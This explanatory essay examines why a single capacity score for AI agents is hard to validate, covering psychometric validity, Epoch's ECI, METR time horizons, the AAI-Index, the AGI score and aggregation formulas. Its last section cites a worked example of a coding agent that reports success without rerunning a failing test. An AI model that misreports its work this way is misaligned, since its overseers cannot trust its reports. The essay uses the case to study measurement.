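# Why a single score for agent capacity is hard to validate

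## What a capacity score claims and what validating it means

A capacity score is a single number meant to summarize how much an AI agent can do. An agent here is an AI model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and lets it work through a task step by step. Validating a capacity score means gathering evidence that the number supports the conclusions people draw from it. Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for this from the 1950s on, for traits such as personality that nobody can check directly, and AI researchers have only recently begun to borrow it.

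Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Two models from the spring of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, came out about two weeks apart and score 144.63 and 147.06 respectively. Someone choosing which of them to build an agent on wants to know what the 2.43-point gap implies.

A higher score for o3 might mean that it is the more capable model, that it is more capable by a definite amount, that it is better at the jobs a particular person has in mind, or that it is the right model to buy or, for a regulator, to watch. People easily move from one of these claims to another because the same score seems to support them all, but each rests on different evidence. Knowing how such scores are produced helps identify that evidence.

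### Two ways of making the number

Some builders list components, measure each one, rescale the results and combine them into a composite index, using a stated formula whose weights they set explicitly. Others fit a statistical model to a collection of test results. The model gives each AI system one unobserved quantity, a latent variable, that accounts for as much as possible of the pattern in its scores. The data largely determine the weights in such a model, though somebody still chose the tests.

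Four scores serve as examples throughout. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes the AAI-Index, a weighted geometric mean of ten axes that include autonomy, planning, memory and tool use. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up ten equally weighted cognitive abilities into an AGI score. A score of 100% represents the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. Epoch AI's ECI is a latent-variable score that combines 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, using the models that took several benchmarks to infer how hard each one is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will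 succeed half the time.

The time horizon does not quite fit this division. METR fits a curve to results, as Epoch AI does, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it rather than on the pattern of AI scores.

The four builders also intend their scores to measure different things. Chojecki wants to capture "what the system can reliably do in open-ended settings". Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and expressly decline to predict automation. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test. Evidence that one score measures what its builder intends would therefore not automatically support the others.

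### What each claim needs

Validating a claim only that o3 ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro requires evidence that the order is stable. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 142.62 to 147.29 for Gemini and 145.34 to 148.51 for o3, so they overlap by almost two points. This overlap doesn't invalidate the ranking, because Epoch AI fits all the models jointly and the errors of two models can be correlated. The useful check would be to resample the benchmarks and refit the index repeatedly, then count how often o3 still ranks higher.

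A claim about the size of the gap also needs a meaningful unit. Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves". In theory, a ten-point difference is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said that five points correspond roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 2.43-point gap would mean tasks about 40% longer. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the time horizon from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

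Even a perfect unit would not be enough to show which tasks an agent can do. METR reports that an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeds every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, fails every time on another third, and varies on the rest. Someone who knows the horizon still does not know which group their own task falls into. Performance also depends on the kind of task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update of November 2026 found models weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

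Validating a score also depends on the decision it will inform. METR reviewed internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice its earlier rate. The benchmark index that Anthropic uses gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. A government that wanted to act on the 1.9 figure would need to know that gains on the index go together with gains in the work it cares about. It would also have to weigh the consequences of acting on a wrong figure, which it cannot do through further benchmarking alone.

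### The terms

The table gives the standard terms with invented examples. Construct validity, which covers most of them, is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give an example of scores that lack it, from the LinkedIn puzzle games, which rate fast players as smarter than 95% of CEOs.

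| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The attribute that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly | An agent's planning ability, or its general capacity |
| Indicator | An observable result that the tester takes as evidence about the construct | The share of 200 travel bookings that the agent completes |
| Reliability | How far a score stays put when only chance changes | The agent completes 61% of the bookings on Monday and 60% on Tuesday |
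| Content validity | How well the tasks cover the important parts of the construct | A test of general capacity that consists only of coding tasks does badly here |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with other measures of the same construct | Two teams build planning tests separately, and both tests rank thirty agents alike |
| Discriminant validity | Separation from measures of different constructs | A planning score that merely tracks how neatly agents format their answers fails |
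| Criterion validity | How well the score predicts an outcome that matters and that someone measured separately | Agents with higher scores resolve more customer complaints the following month |

Reliability is the easiest of these to check, but the uncertainty can still be large. METR runs each task six times, which accounts for chance variation between runs but not for which tasks are in the set. METR (2026) estimated that this second source of uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions, because only about 230 tasks cover everything from one second to more than twenty hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gave an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even a narrow interval would not establish validity. An agent that gets the answer format wrong may fail a test the same way every time, which would make its score highly reliable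 but not a measure of its capacity.

Content validity depends on what the score is meant to measure as much as on the tasks. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They seem a reasonable sample of self-contained technical work, but they cover little of what an agent might do. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

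The rough match between ECI points and doublings of the time horizon is convergent evidence. This evidence is weaker the more the two measures rely on the same kinds of task, because that overlap alone can make them agree.

A planning test has discriminant validity if its scores don't track scores on tests of something else. This requirement is harder to state for a general score, because few things should be unrelated to general capacity. Plausible candidates include the money spent on a run and whether the test questions leaked into the training data. If the score's builder never lists them, nobody can show that the score fails this requirement.

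Establishing criterion validity requires data from outside the tests, which have been scarce. The commentator Naam uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research work than forecasts based on the METR chart imply.

### Three accounts of validity

There is an older disagreement about what this evidence is supposed to establish. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) describes three positions from the theory of psychological testing and asks which of them suits large language models (LLMs).

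Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the set of laws and expected correlations that tie it to other constructs and to observable things. Validating a test then means checking whether its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts. For general agent capacity, someone would first have to specify the network. It might predict that agents with more capacity finish longer tasks and call for human help less often, and that they do both in domains that have little in common.

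Of the four running examples, the AGI score comes closest to having such a web. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognition, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities and predicts that the broad abilities correlate because of a general factor above them. One obstacle to testing this on AI systems is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on long-term memory storage. A correlation requires variation, so the predicted correlations with an ability can't be tested as long as every system scores zero on it.

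Samuel Messick, writing in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validation as testing an interpretation and a use of the scores. This means listing the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion and seeking evidence for each, including evidence about the consequences of using the score. Chojecki, for instance, wants systems to earn higher levels of autonomy through audited performance on his axes. That use would roughly assume that the runs were scored correctly, that the tasks represent the real work, that performance holds up when websites and software change, and that the harm from trusting an agent too far is tolerable. If any of these assumptions fails, the use is not justified, though the same index might still be good for tracking a single agent's progress over some months.

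METR takes a similar view in its FAQ. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because its human testers start each task with little context and because most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and his co-authors set a stricter requirement: the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. A composite index such as the AAI-Index has difficulty meeting it. Raising one axis raises the index by arithmetic, and the formula gives no reason to think that a general capacity drives all ten axes. The ECI fits the requirement better in form, because its statistical model treats one hidden quantity as the source of the results. But fitting the model does not show that the quantity exists, since several separate causes can produce results that one number summarises quite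 well. With agents, it can also be unclear what the attribute belongs to. METR chooses a harness for each model after trials on a small set of tasks, and if the same model would score differently in another harness, the attribute might belong to the model or to the combination of model and harness.

Freiesleben argues for the network account, largely by elimination. He finds the causal account too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study model internals have isolated mechanisms for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning. He also rejects the conclusion that nobody can measure such capabilities in LLMs, because he thinks it would discard language people find useful for describing and predicting what models do. He objects that Messick and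 Kane's account starts too late, since it helps people who already know what they are measuring. Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs typically need an underlying network.

He would have researchers write down the network before they build any benchmark. They would then design a test for each narrow task in it, check that independently built tests of the same task agree (he calls this concurrent validity), combine the task scores into capability scores, and compare the correlations with the predicted ones. If they don't match, either the test or the network may be wrong, and the data don't show which. He would usually suspect the test first, since benchmark design is the less mature craft.

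Borsboom raises the strongest objection to this approach, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Scores can fit the web of correlations even when something other than the construct produces the fit. Freiesleben answers that a causal structure, if it exists, will produce systematic correlations, so fitting the web is at least a necessary condition. He adds that researchers can give one LLM far more tests than any human volunteer would sit, and so can build much richer webs than psychologists have.

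The objection probably applies more strongly to AI than he allows. Developers improve successive models on many tests at once, using more computing power and training aimed at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Most scores then rise together whether or not there is a general attribute, so a network of predictions that are mainly of positive correlations will pass almost regardless. Predictions about what should *not* correlate are more informative, but they are the kind that general capacity is least able to supply. Freiesleben's worked example is also reasoning, a construct with decades of theory behind it, and he treats a general factor above the separate capabilities as optional. His case for networks gives decent support to measuring reasoning carefully, but less to a single number for everything.

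He accepts that the accounts can work together, and that the network account should include more from Messick and Kane once attention shifts to the legal or ethical implications of scores. That shift seems to have happened, since figures such as the 1.9 for Anthropic are already in public debate.

### What benchmark authors do in practice

All three accounts assume that a tester can say what the test is for. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often this holds. They started with 46,114 articles, mostly from 2018 to 2024, from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522. In an earlier trial on 50 hand-labelled articles, the model had reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly kept articles) of 84%. Twenty-nine expert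 reviewers then selected 445 articles that introduced a benchmark and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. About two in five of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. (Bean and colleagues quote the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks in their recommendations, but in their results section it is a share of only those with a definition.) In 61.2% of cases, the construct was a composite of several abilities. One of their examples is "agentic capabilities", whose parts include intent recognition and structured output. They recommend measuring each part of such constructs separately.

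These percentages are less precise than they look. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, with a mean kappa of .524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so they often disagreed about the same paper. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which matter a good deal for capacity scores.

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, and arguably not all of them need to be sound, because flaws peculiar to one test tend to cancel. Bean and colleagues grant that combining several measures of a concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate. But flaws that most tests share do not cancel. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching of answers, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

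## How the formula for combining components shapes the result

Even evaluators who measured every component of an agent without error would still have to put the results on a common scale (normalisation), decide how much each one counts (weights), and decide how far strength in one component can offset weakness in another (compensability). Together these choices make up the aggregation rule of a composite index. They get less attention than the tests, but they can determine which of two agents scores higher, and whether GPT-5 is rated more than halfway to human-level intelligence or less than a fifth of the way.

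### From raw results to the AAI-Index

The ten axes of Chojecki's AAI-Index are autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool economy, self-revision, sociality, embodiment, world-model fidelity and economic throughput. Each axis starts as a raw statistic with its own unit. Autonomy is the average number of actions an agent takes without interruption, as a share of a cap. Economic throughput is the number of tasks completed to a required quality per dollar.

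To make these comparable, he picks two anchors for each axis, a lower one L and an upper one U, and rescales the raw result r:

x = (r − L) / (U − L)

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. With anchors of 2 and 10 tasks per dollar, for example, an agent that completes 4 per dollar gets 0.25. He suggests a well-tuned single language-model agent as the lower anchor, and either an expert team or the ceiling of a hard test set as the upper one.

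The axis scores then go into a weighted geometric mean, where W is the sum of the weights w:

AAI-Index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Eight axes have a weight of 1. Self-revision, the agent's ability to improve itself without human help, has a weight of 1.5, and embodiment has 0.5. For agents that are only software, embodiment drops to 0, while planning, memory and tool economy rise to 1.25 each. Chojecki describes this as redistributing embodiment's 0.5, but the three increases add up to 0.75. This error is harmless because the formula divides by the total weight. He says the software weights are meant to emphasise planning, memory and tools, and he asks anyone who publishes results to compare them with the results from equal weights.

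The formula uses a geometric mean to penalize agents with uneven abilities. On two equally weighted axes, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. An agent that scores 0.5 on both axes gets 0.5 with either mean.

### When one component is zero

A geometric mean multiplies the component scores, so a zero on any axis that has a weight makes the whole index zero. Chojecki lists this as a property of the index, but it means the index can't distinguish two of his own levels. Level AAI-0 is fixed automation, such as a script that copies invoices from one system to another. Level AAI-1 is a language-model agent that plans and uses at least three tools. He defines both as having no self-revision, so both have an index of 0. He separates them with other thresholds, such as a planning score of at least 0.3 for AAI-1.

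Replacing zeros with a small minimum value would avoid this, but the paper states no such floor. Its table of synthetic agents nevertheless gives the script an index of 0.13 and the language-model agent 0.40, though both score 0.00 for self-revision. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because a true score just under 0.005 would bring the language-model agent to only about 0.22. A floor that produced 0.40 would have to be about 0.28, which is more than the 0.27 that the table's self-improving agent scores on the same axis. The other two rows are also higher than the formula allows, at 0.47 instead of 0.44 and 0.59 instead of 0.55. A plain arithmetic mean of the columns happens to reproduce two of the four values. Chojecki says clearly that the numbers are invented and describe no real system, so no finding depends on them, but the table doesn't show how he would treat a zero in practice.

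Zeros would probably be common. If the lower anchor is a well-tuned language-model agent, an agent gets an index of 0 unless it beats the anchor on every axis. Similarly, an agent gets 0 for world-model fidelity, which tests how well its stated probabilities match the facts, if it does even slightly worse than a simple reference predictor.

The sociality axis compares a team of agents with a single agent on the same tasks and measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the team gains. An agent that already does every task perfectly alone leaves no room, so its sociality is 0, which makes its AAI-Index 0 too. Self-revision has the same problem, since an agent at the ceiling of the test cannot show further gains. Chojecki surely doesn't intend a perfect agent to score 0. He could exempt such cases or add a floor, but the size of the floor would then affect the score, as it does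 in a measure discussed below.

The index also lets strengths offset weaknesses more than its outer formula suggests. Memory is the arithmetic mean of how long the agent retains information and how well it finds stored facts, so an agent that forgets almost at once but has perfect retrieval still gets a raw memory score of about 0.5. The paper also describes a further penalty for unevenness, which multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest axis score to the median. This lowers the score of the best synthetic agent from 0.55 to 0.44. The paper recommends reporting both figures.

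### Moving an anchor

Suppose agent A has raw results of 0.3 and 0.9 on two equally weighted axes that run from 0 to 1, and agent B has 0.5 on both. With anchors at 0 and 1, the geometric mean gives A 0.52 and B 0.50. If the builder decides that any ordinary system manages 0.2 on the first axis and moves its lower anchor there, A's score on that axis falls to 0.125 and B's to 0.375. A's overall score is then 0.34 and B's is 0.43, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

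The reversal happens because a geometric mean responds to ratios. Raising the lower anchor subtracts the same amount from both raw results, which is a larger share of the smaller one. If the lower anchor stays at 0, moving the upper anchor divides every score by the same number, so the order doesn't change unless a result hits the ceiling. Changing the anchors can also reverse the order under an arithmetic mean. If the first axis runs from 0.2 to 0.6, A's mean falls from 0.60 to 0.58 and B's rises from 0.50 to 0.63.

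Chojecki asks builders to publish the anchors, keep them fixed while a leaderboard runs, and always show the raw results. This stops people from adjusting the anchors after seeing who wins, but it does not help them choose the anchors, and the paper gives two standards for the upper one. The main definition sets it at an expert team or a test ceiling, while a later section sets it at a well-educated adult between the 50th and 75th percentile. An agent could score 1 by the second standard and well below 1 by the first.

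He also claims that the index does not depend on how one stretches the raw scale, as long as order is preserved, because the rescaling step removes the difference. That is true for a change of units, such as from dollars to cents, if the anchors are converted too, but not for a nonlinear change. With anchors at 1 and 100 tasks per dollar, an agent that completes 10 tasks per dollar scores 0.09. If the builder measures the logarithm of tasks per dollar instead, the same agent scores 0.50.

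A week after the AAI-Index appeared, *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025) set out axioms that any score of this kind should satisfy and presented the index as a special case. One step in the paper deals with the problem of shape by replacing each raw score with its position in a distribution of scores, which stays the same however the scale is stretched. The result then depends on which distribution the builder uses.

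His worked example of a rule that satisfies the axioms is also quite different from a geometric mean. It takes a weighted average over families of tasks, then subtracts λ times the variance between families and a penalty for cost. A zero in one family no longer makes the whole score zero. But λ is a free parameter, and in the simplest version, which leaves out cost, its value determines whether A or B scores higher. A leads by 0.51 to 0.50 at λ = 1, but B leads by 0.50 to 0.42 at λ = 2.

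### The same ten numbers, from 58% to nothing

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is a plain sum, with up to 10 points for each domain. GPT-5 gets 9 for general knowledge, 10 each for reading and writing and for mathematics, 7 for reasoning, 5 for working memory, 0 for long-term memory storage, 4 for memory retrieval, 4 for vision, 6 for hearing and 3 for speed. These make 58%. (The parts that the paper lists under working memory add up to 4 rather than 5, which would give the 57% quoted earlier. The calculations below use 58%, as the main critic of the score does.)

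When component scores are added, a gain in one can fully make up for a shortfall in another. GPT-5 gained 6 points over GPT-4 in mathematics and 4 in reading and writing. Raising GPT-4's score for storing new memories from zero to a normal adult's level would have added the same 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues take care that a system can't use one ability to get around a missing one on their individual tests, but adding the scores allows strengths to offset missing abilities in the total. Chojecki calls their score "non-compensatory in spirit", which is hard to reconcile with adding the components.

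Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this compensation. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, because abilities depend on each other and the weakest can limit the whole. He therefore replaces the sum with a family of generalised means. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the mean is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The generalized mean is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest single score as p falls far below −1. Smaller values of p therefore let high scores make up less for low ones. GPT-5 scores 58% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and about 0% at p = −0.5 and below. Fourati's summary figure, which he calls the area under the curve, is the average score from p = −1 to p = 1. It is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

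The 16% should look odd, because GPT-5 has a zero and its geometric mean ought to be 0. It isn't, because Fourati replaces any zero with a constant, 10⁻⁶, to keep the calculation from breaking down. The other nine scores, written as fractions, multiply to 0.00907. Multiplying this by 10⁻⁶ and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%. (His formula puts the scores on a scale of 0 to 100, where the same constant would give 10%. The published figure requires a scale of 0 to 1.) Other constants give very different results for the same model:

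| Value put in place of GPT-5's zero | Geometric mean | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 8% | 23% |
| 10⁻⁶ (Fourati's choice) | 16% | 24% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |
| 5% | 46% | 45% |

By comparison, correcting the working-memory score from 5 points to 4 lowers the geometric mean only from 16% to 15%. A constant that most readers would take for a programming detail affects the result far more than a measurement error in one domain.

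Fourati says the constant can stand for the least competence a test could detect. If so, 10⁻⁶ is much too small. The AGI score is counted in whole points, so the smallest result above zero in any domain is 10%, and a system with 4% of an adult's ability might well score zero. On that reading, the last row of the table is at least as reasonable as the second. Fourati also calls 24% an upper bound, since the domain scores are themselves averages that hide weak spots. The averages do hide weak spots, as GPT-5's 70% for reasoning falls to 19% under a weighted geometric mean of its parts with the same constant. But 24% is not an upper bound, because a 1% floor raises it to 36%.

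The area under the curve depends less on small constants than the geometric mean does, but it also depends on the range of p, which is a free choice. Fourati chose −1 to 1 as a moderate range between rules that hide failures and rules that collapse. This is a reasonable compromise, but the same reasoning would allow other endpoints. GPT-5's curve is almost flat at zero for negative p, so half of that range adds practically nothing to the area. Averaging from p = 0 to p = 1 instead gives about 46%.

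The score also depends on how the domains are divided. If the storage and retrieval of long-term memories counted as one domain, with a score of 20%, the arithmetic mean over nine domains would be 62%. The geometric mean would be 55%, with no constant needed, because the zero would be averaged into the combined domain's score.

The choice of formula can change a ranking even when no component score is zero. Fourati also applies his method to 17 benchmarks from a Google evaluation report. On these, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has the higher arithmetic mean (58.2% to 56.5%), but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the higher geometric mean (42.3% to 39.7%). The reversal comes from one test of understanding screenshots, where GPT-5.1 scores 3.5% and Claude scores 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on both means. Whether the test should count so heavily depends on whether the job involves operating a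 screen, which neither mean reflects.

### Do weak abilities really hold back strong ones?

Fourati supports his stricter rule with research showing that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and that limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning. The correlation between abilities is weak evidence of whether one can make up for another. The second finding is more relevant, but applying it through a geometric mean can count the same weakness twice. If GPT-5's lack of long-term memory damaged its reasoning on the test, the reasoning score already includes the damage, and the geometric mean then lowers the total again.

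His argument is stronger for work that the tests leave out, such as a project lasting months in which an agent must remember what it agreed with a client. Excellent mathematics may not help an agent that forgets the client, but the missing memory hardly matters for translating one letter. Whether a strength can make up for a weakness therefore seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the nature of intelligence. A builder could investigate this by checking whether agents with one severe weakness fail at the work in question.

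Fourati checks his scores against results on other benchmarks. He compares his 24% for GPT-5 with its results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, where the Pro version scored about 18% and the High setting about 10%. He concludes that 24% is closer to the truth than 58%. He also compares his 7% for GPT-4 with its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

This is weak evidence. A percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of adult cognitive ability measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal. Any rule that produces low numbers will look accurate next to a benchmark on which models do badly. The plain geometric mean does better on this check than Fourati's measure, since its 16% is closer to the benchmark's 18% than his 24% is. He also uses a different benchmark for each model, so the check doesn't compare models on the same outside test.

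In his appendix, Gemini 3 Pro has an area under the curve of 67% on the 17 benchmarks but scores 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which is one of them. These benchmarks differ from the ten domains, so the gap does not directly refute the GPT-5 comparison, but it does show that the measure doesn't generally match ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 scores have also risen quickly, and in February 2026 Google announced a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than four times GPT-5 Pro's result a few months earlier. If agreement with ARC-AGI-2 showed that a measure of general intelligence was well calibrated, that measure would have had to rise about as fast. A more useful test would score many models both ways and check whether those with more even profiles do better on the outside task than their arithmetic means predict.

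### What older indices ran into

Statisticians who rank countries have also argued for decades about how to combine components into one score. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example with four equally weighted indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

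The handbook also warns that people misread weights. Those who build an index tend to set weights by how important they consider each component, but in an additive index the weights determine how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, a one-point gain on income exactly offsets a one-point loss on health. The handbook recommends recalculating an index under other reasonable choices before publishing it, which is called sensitivity analysis.

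In a geometric mean, the exchange rates between components also change with the scores. The synthetic self-improving agent in Chojecki's table scores 0.68 for autonomy, which has a weight of 1, and 0.27 for self-revision, which has a weight of 1.5. At these scores, a small gain in self-revision raises the combined score 3.8 times as much as the same gain in autonomy, although its weight is only 1.5 times as large. If the self-revision score were 0.01, the ratio would be about 100.

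The best-known case is the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Until 2010 the index used an arithmetic mean of the three. UNDP then switched to a geometric mean so that a country could no longer fully offset a bad result in one component with a good result in another. Fourati proposes essentially the same change for AGI.

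In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per person would offset a one-year fall in life expectancy in a country's index. The amount was several thousand dollars a year in the richest countries and about 50 cents a year in Zimbabwe. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore rise in the index with very little economic growth, and Ravallion thought most users would not realise this.

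The Zimbabwean figure is low largely because of the lower anchor for income. UNDP had set it at $163 a year, the lowest income on record, which was Zimbabwe's own in 2008. The 2010 report put the country's income at $176. Its income component was therefore barely above zero, so one more dollar raised it by about 7%, whereas one more year of life raised the health component by about 4%. The following year UNDP lowered the anchor to $100. With Zimbabwe's other figures unchanged, this raises the implied value of a year of life from about 50 cents to almost $4.

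Ravallion argued that a different function could have limited compensation without such extreme exchange rates, and he asked UNDP to state the trade-offs openly. He did not want to return to the old arithmetic mean. An AI index with a geometric mean and a lower anchor near the level of current systems would have the same weakness. If an agent scored just above the anchor on one axis, a trivial improvement there could more than offset a serious decline on another, even though builders choose the geometric mean to prevent compensation.

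### The case for publishing a formula anyway

Defenders of composite indices reply that nobody can summarise without weighting. Leaving a component out gives it a weight of zero. Equal weights are also a choice, and in the AGI score they make planning count for 1% of the total, the same as the speed and accuracy of moving a mouse pointer. A buyer who rejects every index and studies ten separate scores still has to weigh them to pick an agent, and does so privately. Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that people who choose the weights in poverty measures should make their judgments clear enough for the public to examine.

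Hendrycks and colleagues published the domain scores behind their AGI score and the points for the parts within each domain, so Fourati could recalculate the total under other rules, and others can recalculate his. He recommends publishing the arithmetic mean with the whole curve beside it, and doesn't claim that his own figure should replace all others. He says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

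This reply works well for weights that people can see and understand, but less well for the floor of 10⁻⁶ or an income anchor of $163, which are just as public but which few readers would think to question. Disagreements about weights are also hard to settle unless the score has a specific purpose. Someone hiring an agent for customer service can ask which abilities the work uses and how much harm a failure in each would cause, but a score for general capacity has no particular job on which to base the weights.

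GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and higher in seven, so no choice of positive weights, exponent or floor puts GPT-4 ahead. But the formula does change the size of GPT-5's lead. Its score is about twice GPT-4's by the arithmetic mean and more than three times as high by the area under the curve.

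## Whether having the parts of an agent amounts to competence

A memory score can record whether an agent has a memory store, or how often the agent remembers the right thing when it needs it. Scores for planners and tools can differ in the same way. Memory stores, planners, tools, permissions, parameters and training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) are all structural components, which are part of an agent's make-up rather than its results. They are convenient to score because an evaluator can often read them off a specification without running any tests. But using them to measure competence still requires evidence that agents with more of them do better work.

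### A checklist score

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of controls for supervising the agents a company uses. The controls include an Agency-Risk Index, which determines how closely the company watches each agent. An assessor rates the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (whether the agent keeps its state from one session to the next). The index averages the ratings within each dimension, averages the three dimensions and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Because each dimension has four criteria, the index weights all twelve equally and equals the total of the ratings divided by 36, although Wang and colleagues say it weights the dimensions equally rather than the individual criteria.

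An agent scores 0 for memory if it retains nothing between interactions, 1 if it keeps context within a session, 2 if it has persistent memory with selective retention, and 3 if it has a hierarchical memory that can forget and consolidate. An agent with hierarchical memory scores 3 even if it regularly retrieves the wrong customer's file. The score for decision authority reflects an agent's permissions rather than its ability, with 0 if a human must approve every action and 3 if the agent acts alone and reports afterwards. Suppose an agent has 17 points, or 0.47 on the index, including a 0 for decision authority. This places it among the "semi-agentic systems". If its owner stops requiring approvals, its score rises to 20 points, or 0.56, which places it among the "highly capable agents" even though its abilities haven't improved.

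It may well be right for a risk index used in supervision to count permissions, since a careless agent that can move money on its own deserves more attention than a brilliant one that can only draft letters. But it would be a mistake to read the index as a capacity score, though the name of the higher tier could suggest otherwise. Some of the ratings come closer to measuring performance. For instance, an agent must improve systematically from feedback to get a 2 for learning, though the rating scale sets no test for this. Wang and colleagues tested their whole system on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, where it detected 99.81% of violations, but that doesn't show that agents with a higher index cause more trouble.

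### Having a memory and using it

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) distinguish between having a substrate, such as a memory store, a tool set or a planner, and using it. They score only the use. An agent with an adequate memory store can still score badly if it fails to reconcile new information with what it has stored.

Four of their five criteria correspond to components of an agent. Temporal continuity corresponds to memory, adaptive interaction to planning, multimodal coordination to tools, and context sensitivity to control flow, the logic that determines what the agent does next and when it stops. The fifth is metacognitive monitoring, or how well the agent tracks and regulates its own run. Current agents usually have no component for this.

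To test memory, an evaluator inserts facts that contradict later inputs, or lengthens the gap between a fact and the moment the agent needs it. To test planning, the evaluator puts different kinds of errors into tool outputs and checks whether the agent changes its approach or repeats the failed call. Upreti and colleagues propose ablation (removing a component and measuring what changes) only for tools and modalities such as text and images. The agent does the tasks with all the tools or modalities and then with each one alone, and it gets credit for coordination only if it does better with all of them than with the best single one. For example, an agent gets no credit if it answers questions about pictures equally well without seeing them.

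Upreti and colleagues work through the example of a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent correctly changes a "<" to "<=", gets a different failure, and mistakenly restores the "<" when it edits the file again. Then it reports success without rerunning the test. This agent could read files, run tests and form hypotheses, so a list of its parts would show nothing missing. Upreti and colleagues trace the failure to how the agent used memory, planning and control flow. But they have not yet run their tests on real agents, and they warn that a single error can lower several of the scores at once.

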